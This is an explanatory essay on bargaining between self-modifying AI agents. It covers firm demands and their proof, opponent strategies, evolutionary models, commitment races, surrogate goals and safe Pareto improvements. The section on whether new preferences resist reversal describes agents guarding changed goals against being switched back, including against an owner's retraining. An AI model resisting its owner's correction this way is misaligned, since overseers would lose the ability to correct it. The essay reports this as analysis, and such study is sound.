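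How long a change has to last depends on how long the opponent can wait. Suppose the opponent offers $50, keeps the offer open until a deadline, and expects a 5% chance each month that the prover will revert and accept it. The chance of a reversal passes 40% after ten months, so the opponent should resist if the deadline is at least that far away. If the monthly chance is 1%, passing 40% takes 51 months. The opponent does even better if it can wait until the last day and then raise its offer to $80. It loses nothing by waiting, so even a small chance of reversal is a reason not to concede early.

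The prover's new preferences have to last until the opponent makes its final payment. If the opponent pays $80 in cash at once, a later reversal makes no difference. But suppose it agrees to pay $8 a year for ten years, and no court will enforce the agreement. After two years, the opponent could offer $4 a year for the remaining eight, and a prover that had returned to its old preferences would accept rather than get nothing more. An opponent that expects this could agree to $80 at the start without expecting to pay it all.

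A reversal helps the opponent in the $100 split, but it could ruin a partner when an agent has changed its preferences to win that partner's trust. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants paperclips and gives itself some fondness for thumbtacks so that it can work with a machine that wants thumbtacks. The thumbtack machine has little reason to trust its partner if the next modification could easily erase that fondness. The thumbtack machine might build half the paperclips first and then get nothing in return.

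### Would the new preferences resist reversal?

An agent must be able to rewrite itself to adopt a firm demand, but that same ability makes it doubtful that the demand will last. If it could change on Monday to get $80, it could presumably change back on Tuesday to get $50.

One can argue, however, that the AI wouldn't want to reverse the change on Tuesday, because it would judge the reversal by its new preferences, under which accepting $50 is worse than getting nothing. An agent's usual reason for protecting its goals applies to new goals as well as old ones. Miller and colleagues therefore predict that agents that have changed will take precautions against being switched back. They add that the expected cost of these precautions makes changing less attractive. In the $100 split, a change that is certain to succeed gains $30 by the old preferences, so precautions costing more than $30 would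 outweigh the gain. The changed agent might still spend more than that, because it would no longer judge the expense by its old preferences.

This is a good argument against voluntary reversals for agents that judge the future by their current preferences, but not for the agents discussed earlier that judge each future by the preferences they will have then. It also gives little protection against an owner who can retrain the AI or restore an old copy, unless the AI can stop the owner, which few owners would want.

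The prover can also lose its reason to keep a new preference. If it wants only to get at least $80 from this particular split, it might not mind returning to its old preference once it has the money. That would be harmless after a single cash payment, but not if the two sides expected to bargain again.

Even an agent that protects its new preferences may agree to change them again for the same kind of reason that it changed them the first time. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A more hostile AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree, because by their shared preferences the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after two voluntary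 changes, each an improvement by the preferences it had at the time.

To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could include a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original preferences. If it did this every time, a new change would have to be an improvement by all the preferences it had ever had. In the $100 split, going back to accepting $50 would be better by the prover's old preferences but worse by its new ones, so it would fail this requirement. However, the original agent also wants to keep its future self flexible, so it might limit that self's ability to add further restrictions. Other agents will trust it less if its earlier preferences have made the current ones easier to change.

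The prover could instead give up the ability to rewrite itself. If this had little downside and were easy to verify, refusing would look suspicious, as would lacking an easily obtained certificate. But it would also prevent the prover from correcting mistakes or adapting to the next opponent, so even an honest prover might refuse. The opponent would also need proof that nobody, including the prover and its owner, could still change the prover. A prover that could prove this could probably also prove that a gate stops it from accepting $50, which would be enough for a single deal.

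## When the opponent believes the proof and still does not yield

An opponent may offer $50 to an agent that firmly demands $80 because it doubts that the demand is real or will last. Better evidence can settle that doubt. But an opponent may also believe the demand is real and lasting and still refuse to reward it, in which case no amount of evidence will get the agent $80.

If the prover has already changed and the opponent knows this, refusing to yield gains nothing and costs the prover $80 and the opponent $20. Refusing can be rational only because of its effect on agents that haven't changed yet. A prover that expects a $50 offer whatever it proves has no reason to change, and the opponent then keeps $50. So the opponent has its own credibility problem, because it must convince provers, before they change, that it would give up $20 rather than yield.

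### Refusing to look at the evidence

A firm demand can't influence an opponent that never learns about it. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, can't understand it or can't control himself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he argued that poor communication may favour a bargaining party that everyone knows can't receive messages, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it from making its own. In his example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one might threaten to raise some unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. If the other country's negotiators have no authority even to discuss other goods, the threat has to wait for another occasion.

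An AI opponent could likewise refuse every attestation report and every offer of source code. If the prover knows this, it does best by keeping its preferences unchanged. However, the opponent would gain by looking in secret. Suppose that a share q of provers change anyway. An opponent that offers every prover $50 averages 50(1 − q) dollars, because the changed ones reject it. If the opponent secretly looks and concedes to the changed provers, it averages 20q dollars more. A prover that works this out may change its preferences because it expects the opponent to look.

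The opponent would therefore have to prove that it hasn't looked and won't. This is hard because it could learn of the change in many ways, including from a third party the prover has told. The opponent could hand the decision to a small attested program that offers $50 and reads no messages, but then it would be relying on a commitment rather than on ignorance.

### Binding itself first

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know the least that the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, and the other side can only accept or refuse it. If only some people belong to this culture, they have an advantage over everyone else, who cannot make an offer that others regard as final.

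If the opponent binds itself to give no more than $50 before the prover changes its preferences, the prover has no reason to change them. But an opponent that can do this has little reason to stop at an even split. It could bind itself to keep $80, and the prover could do the same, so each side wants to commit first.

Suppose two sides are dividing $100 and each can lock in a demand for $80, but news of the demand takes time to arrive. With probability s, both lock in before hearing from the other, and both get nothing. Otherwise the slower side hears in time and settles for $20, and each side is equally likely to be slower. Racing to lock in first is worth 50(1 − s) dollars on average, while letting the other side win is worth $20, so racing is better whenever s is below 0.6. Both sides may therefore race at considerable risk of getting nothing, even though both would do better if neither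 raced and they split the money evenly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives a similar example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The AIs could instead promise to drop their demands if they clash. But each might expect the other to exploit the promise by demanding more, and so make its demand unconditional.

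### Bargaining with the preferences an agent used to have

The opponent could also adopt a standing policy of treating every agent as if it still had its original preferences. It would offer $50 to any agent that would have accepted $50 before changing its preferences. It can examine all the evidence without weakening this policy, because the evidence doesn't affect the offer.

The policy costs the opponent $20 whenever it meets an agent that has changed its preferences anyway. If every prover would change without the policy, the opponent would average $20 by conceding. With the policy, it gets $50 from provers that keep their original preferences and nothing from the rest. So it gains if the policy deters more than 40% of provers.

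An opponent is tempted to abandon its policy of refusing when the policy has just failed to deter a prover. In a single encounter, nothing stops the opponent from taking the $20. If it expects more encounters, refusing costs $20 now but saves $30 for each later prover that it deters, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters, on average, more than two provers for every three refusals. In a large population, however, most of those later provers will meet somebody else, so each opponent would rather leave the refusing to others. An AI opponent could avoid the temptation the same way a prover would make its proof, by publishing the policy as a short program and attesting that the program is running.

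"Original preferences" are also hard to define. An agent that demands $80 because somebody else has offered it $80 hasn't changed its preferences, and refusing it would lose a deal needlessly. If a company trains a new AI to be firm from the start, the AI has no earlier preferences, and the opponent would have to consider the company's preferences instead. Provers that know about the policy will try to hide their history. The opponent would then need evidence of what an agent used to want, but most methods for proving a firm demand show only what the agent wants or does now.

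Present-day language models don't follow any consistent policy of this kind. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary trials in which some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but an AI's response to a firm demand could owe more to its training data than to any strategy.

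### When both sides can prove a firm demand

Finally, the opponent could prove that it has a firm demand of its own. How often two such demands are incompatible depends on how many agents choose to be firm.

Suppose agents in a large population meet in random pairs to split $100 and can see each other's preferences perfectly. When a firm agent meets an ordinary one, the firm agent gets $80 and the ordinary agent gets $20. Two ordinary agents get $50 each, and two firm agents get nothing. If x is the share of agents that are firm, a firm agent averages 80(1 − x) and an ordinary agent averages 50(1 − x) + 20x. These averages are equal when x is 0.6. Agents earn more by being firm when x is below 0.6 and by being ordinary when it is above, so they change their preferences until the population settles at 60% firm.

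If nobody could prove firmness, every meeting would end in an even split and everyone would get $50. One agent that can prove a firm demand gains $30 from an ordinary opponent. But when every agent can do it, 36% of meetings are between two firm agents and end without a deal, and everyone averages $32, which is $18 less than if nobody could.

The same calculation for other firm demands gives these figures:

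| Firm demand | Share of agents that are firm | Meetings without a deal | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $70 | 40% | 16% | $42 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |

Modest demands do little damage, but agents that can choose their own demands won't keep them modest. In the population where 60% of agents demand $80, a newcomer that demands $90 gets it from the ordinary agents who make up the other 40%, because they would still rather have $10 than nothing. The newcomer averages $36, more than any other agent.

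Agents that check before choosing don't solve the problem either. Suppose an adaptable agent demands $80 from ordinary agents, yields to firm ones (those that always demand $80) and splits evenly with its own kind. When it first appears in the population that is 60% firm, it averages $44 while the others average $32, so adaptable agents soon replace the ordinary ones. But firm agents get $80 from adaptable agents too, so the population ends up 60% firm again and the average returns to $32.

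### What published models predict

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, models bargaining among obstinate agents, which make the same demand of everyone, and sophisticated agents, which adapt to what they expect the other side to do. When the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an even split.

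This suggests that a firm demand for $50 is a better defence than a firm demand for $80. Agents that insist on half lose nothing when they meet each other or an ordinary agent. A newcomer that demands $80 gets nothing from them, so it averages more than $50 only if over 62.5% of the population gives in. An opponent that commits to demanding $50 only after a prover has irreversibly demanded $80 still gets nothing.

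Ellingsen's result changes when the environment is noisy enough. Sophisticated agents, which adapt to their opponents' demands, then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict. In a working-paper version, Ellingsen (1995) summarised the reason as "flexibility attracts greediness." A likely explanation is that two agents that each insist on $50 can't agree if the prize turns out to be $90, while an adaptable agent can accept the remaining $40. Uncertainty therefore helps adaptable agents survive, and greedy agents can exploit them. Rival AIs would often bargain over things of uncertain value, such as a new market, so the noisy case is probably more relevant to them.

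Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, started from evidence that people become tougher when they bargain, for instance by overvaluing what they own. Like the biases that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel studied, this toughness can benefit the bargainer if the opponent sees it. Heifetz and Segev identified a class of bargaining procedures under which a population ends up moderately tough.

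A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose that each dollar of toughness gets an agent one more dollar from any deal but adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance that the talks fail. An agent with toughness t that meets an agent with toughness u averages

(50 + t − u)(1 − 0.016(t + u)).

This is highest when t is 6.25, whatever u is. If everyone is that tough, one meeting in five fails and everyone averages $40. Agents stop at $6.25 because each extra dollar makes every deal less likely, including those with ordinary agents. If ordinary agents always give way to a firm demand, nothing similar restrains it.

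Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, are more pessimistic about the effects of toughness. They took a standard model of bargaining under the threat of war and let the actors' feelings about conflict differ from its material costs. "Irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also have more wasteful conflicts, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some conflict. Ellingsen's even split with no conflict therefore depends on his assumptions, particularly that both sides know the size of the prize.

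An AI that can rewrite itself doesn't have to wait for selection to change its preferences, as the populations in these models do. It could work out in advance that everyone loses money if everyone is firm, but it would still gain by being firm if it expected others to yield.

### Why the two sides may fail to reach an equilibrium

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a model of bargaining between AIs that can make such commitments. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides the interaction into two phases. In the second phase, the agents tell each other their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, and they follow programs that they chose earlier. The first phase ends when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent can do three kinds of thing:

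- Commit to limits on its own program, possibly only in part, for example by handing its later decisions to a successor.
- Open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments.
- Prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, so it doesn't address how an AI could prove a commitment. It includes only two agents, so reputation plays no part, and it leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers. It is more flexible about timing than most earlier work, because the agents can commit at different times and in stages, and news of a commitment can arrive late.

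DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. In the $100 split, an agent should be firm if it thinks the other side is less than 60% likely to be firm. If two agents each put that chance at 50%, both lock in a demand for $80 and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, but either would have gotten $20 by yielding to the other's demand.

Even when programs can read each other, both may refuse to yield. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time and prefer different slots. Each thinks the other's program will probably give way only to a program that insists unconditionally. Both therefore submit programs that insist unconditionally, and the meeting doesn't happen.

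More information would correct such beliefs, but an agent may have a reason to avoid it. If an agent usually reads its opponent's commitment before making its own, the opponent can commit to a high demand and expect the agent to yield. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might therefore close its communication channels until it can make the commitment it wants, to show that nobody can influence it before then. He adds that this is risky because the other agent might do the same. In this model, refusing to look and committing early are part of the same strategy, and both make a clash more likely.

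### Making failed bargains less harmful

The same ability to prove what an AI wants could make failures less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on who would have won or what would be fair.

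One way to get such an improvement is a surrogate goal, which Baumann proposed as a decoy for extortionists. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob has an AI agent, and his business rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success at the same cost. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing. If the advertisements would have cost him $500 and his agent refuses one threat in five, he saves $100 per threat on average.

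Alice will switch only if she believes the agent really cares about the burned money. A surrogate goal is therefore a change in preferences that needs proof, like a firm demand. But an opponent that recognises a firm demand loses $30, whereas Alice loses nothing by recognising Bob's surrogate goal, so she has no reason to refuse to look at the proof. The two threats are equally good for her, so she also has no strong reason to switch, but Bob can give her one by making his agent slightly more responsive to the new threat than to the old one.

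Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond the same way to both kinds of threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried several methods on models such as GPT-4. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the original.

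The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In unrelated situations where money might burn, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. Alice could read the code that connects the steps, but she would still have to trust the model to detect and translate threats correctly. The scenarios were simple, because the agent could only give in or refuse.

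### Would safer failures lead to higher demands?

Two firm agents in the $100 split could try something similar by committing to a fallback, such as $20 each if their demands clash. They would have to commit before changing their preferences, because afterwards they would both reject $20. If 60% of the population stayed firm, the fallback would raise a firm agent's average from $32 to $44 and cost ordinary agents nothing.

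But the fallback also makes it safer to be firm, so more agents will be.

| Fallback for each firm agent | Share of agents that become firm | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $32 |
| $10 | 75% | $27.50 |
| $20 | 100% | $20 |
| $40 | 100% | $40 |

A fallback of $20 therefore leaves everyone worse off than no fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and suggests that agents take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. To check this, an agent would need evidence of what the other side would have demanded without the fallback, which may be even harder to prove than what it demands now.

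DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that, under certain conditions, each agent will want to use a program that renegotiates when demands clash. Each agent is then guaranteed at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other would help one side without hurting the other. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, lists the conditions. The agents must choose their programs independently, each program must be fully credible, and no agent may believe that others will bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate.

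This guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender, as in a nuclear war. It doesn't help in the $100 split if any division is possible, because an agent's least favorite efficient outcome gives it zero, the same as when the talks fail. If the only possible divisions were $80–$20, $50–$50 and $20–$80, each agent would be guaranteed at least $20.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to avoid changing the agents' incentives at all. They replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs, and assume players will play both in the same way. To keep the structure, they multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. In one version of Chicken, where two drivers each hope the other will swerve, they halve every payoff and add 2.5. Each driver's payoff from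 a crash is then −2 instead of −9, and no outcome is worse for either driver. This is possible because the drivers have an option they would never normally choose but that gives them a higher total payoff.

The $100 split has no spare value of that kind, because a division of $80 and $20 already uses all the money. The new game therefore can't improve on it for either side. Any such rule that leaves both $80 and $20 unchanged also leaves $0 unchanged, so a clash would still give both agents nothing.

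Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor. Before two agents know whether they will clash, they could agree that an outsider will collect the $100 if they do. With a 36% chance of a clash, this right is worth $36, so a buyer might pay each agent $18 in advance. Each agent's average would rise from $32 to $50. The agents would have no extra reason to be firm, because they keep the $18 whatever happens. However, two agents that secretly planned to split evenly could sell the right and leave the buyer with nothing, so the buyer would also need proof of how they will bargain.

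Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Macé and colleagues describe two parties that would both rather hold a lottery than fight over a territory. One wants the odds to match its chance of winning a war, while the other insists on even odds, so they could still end up fighting. Even an improvement that both sides accept may not be their best choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses Oesterheld's objection that showing an improved strategy beats an agent's default doesn't show that the agent should choose it over other alternatives. Bob is better off with a surrogate goal than without one, but he might do better still if he could prove that his agent ignores all threats.
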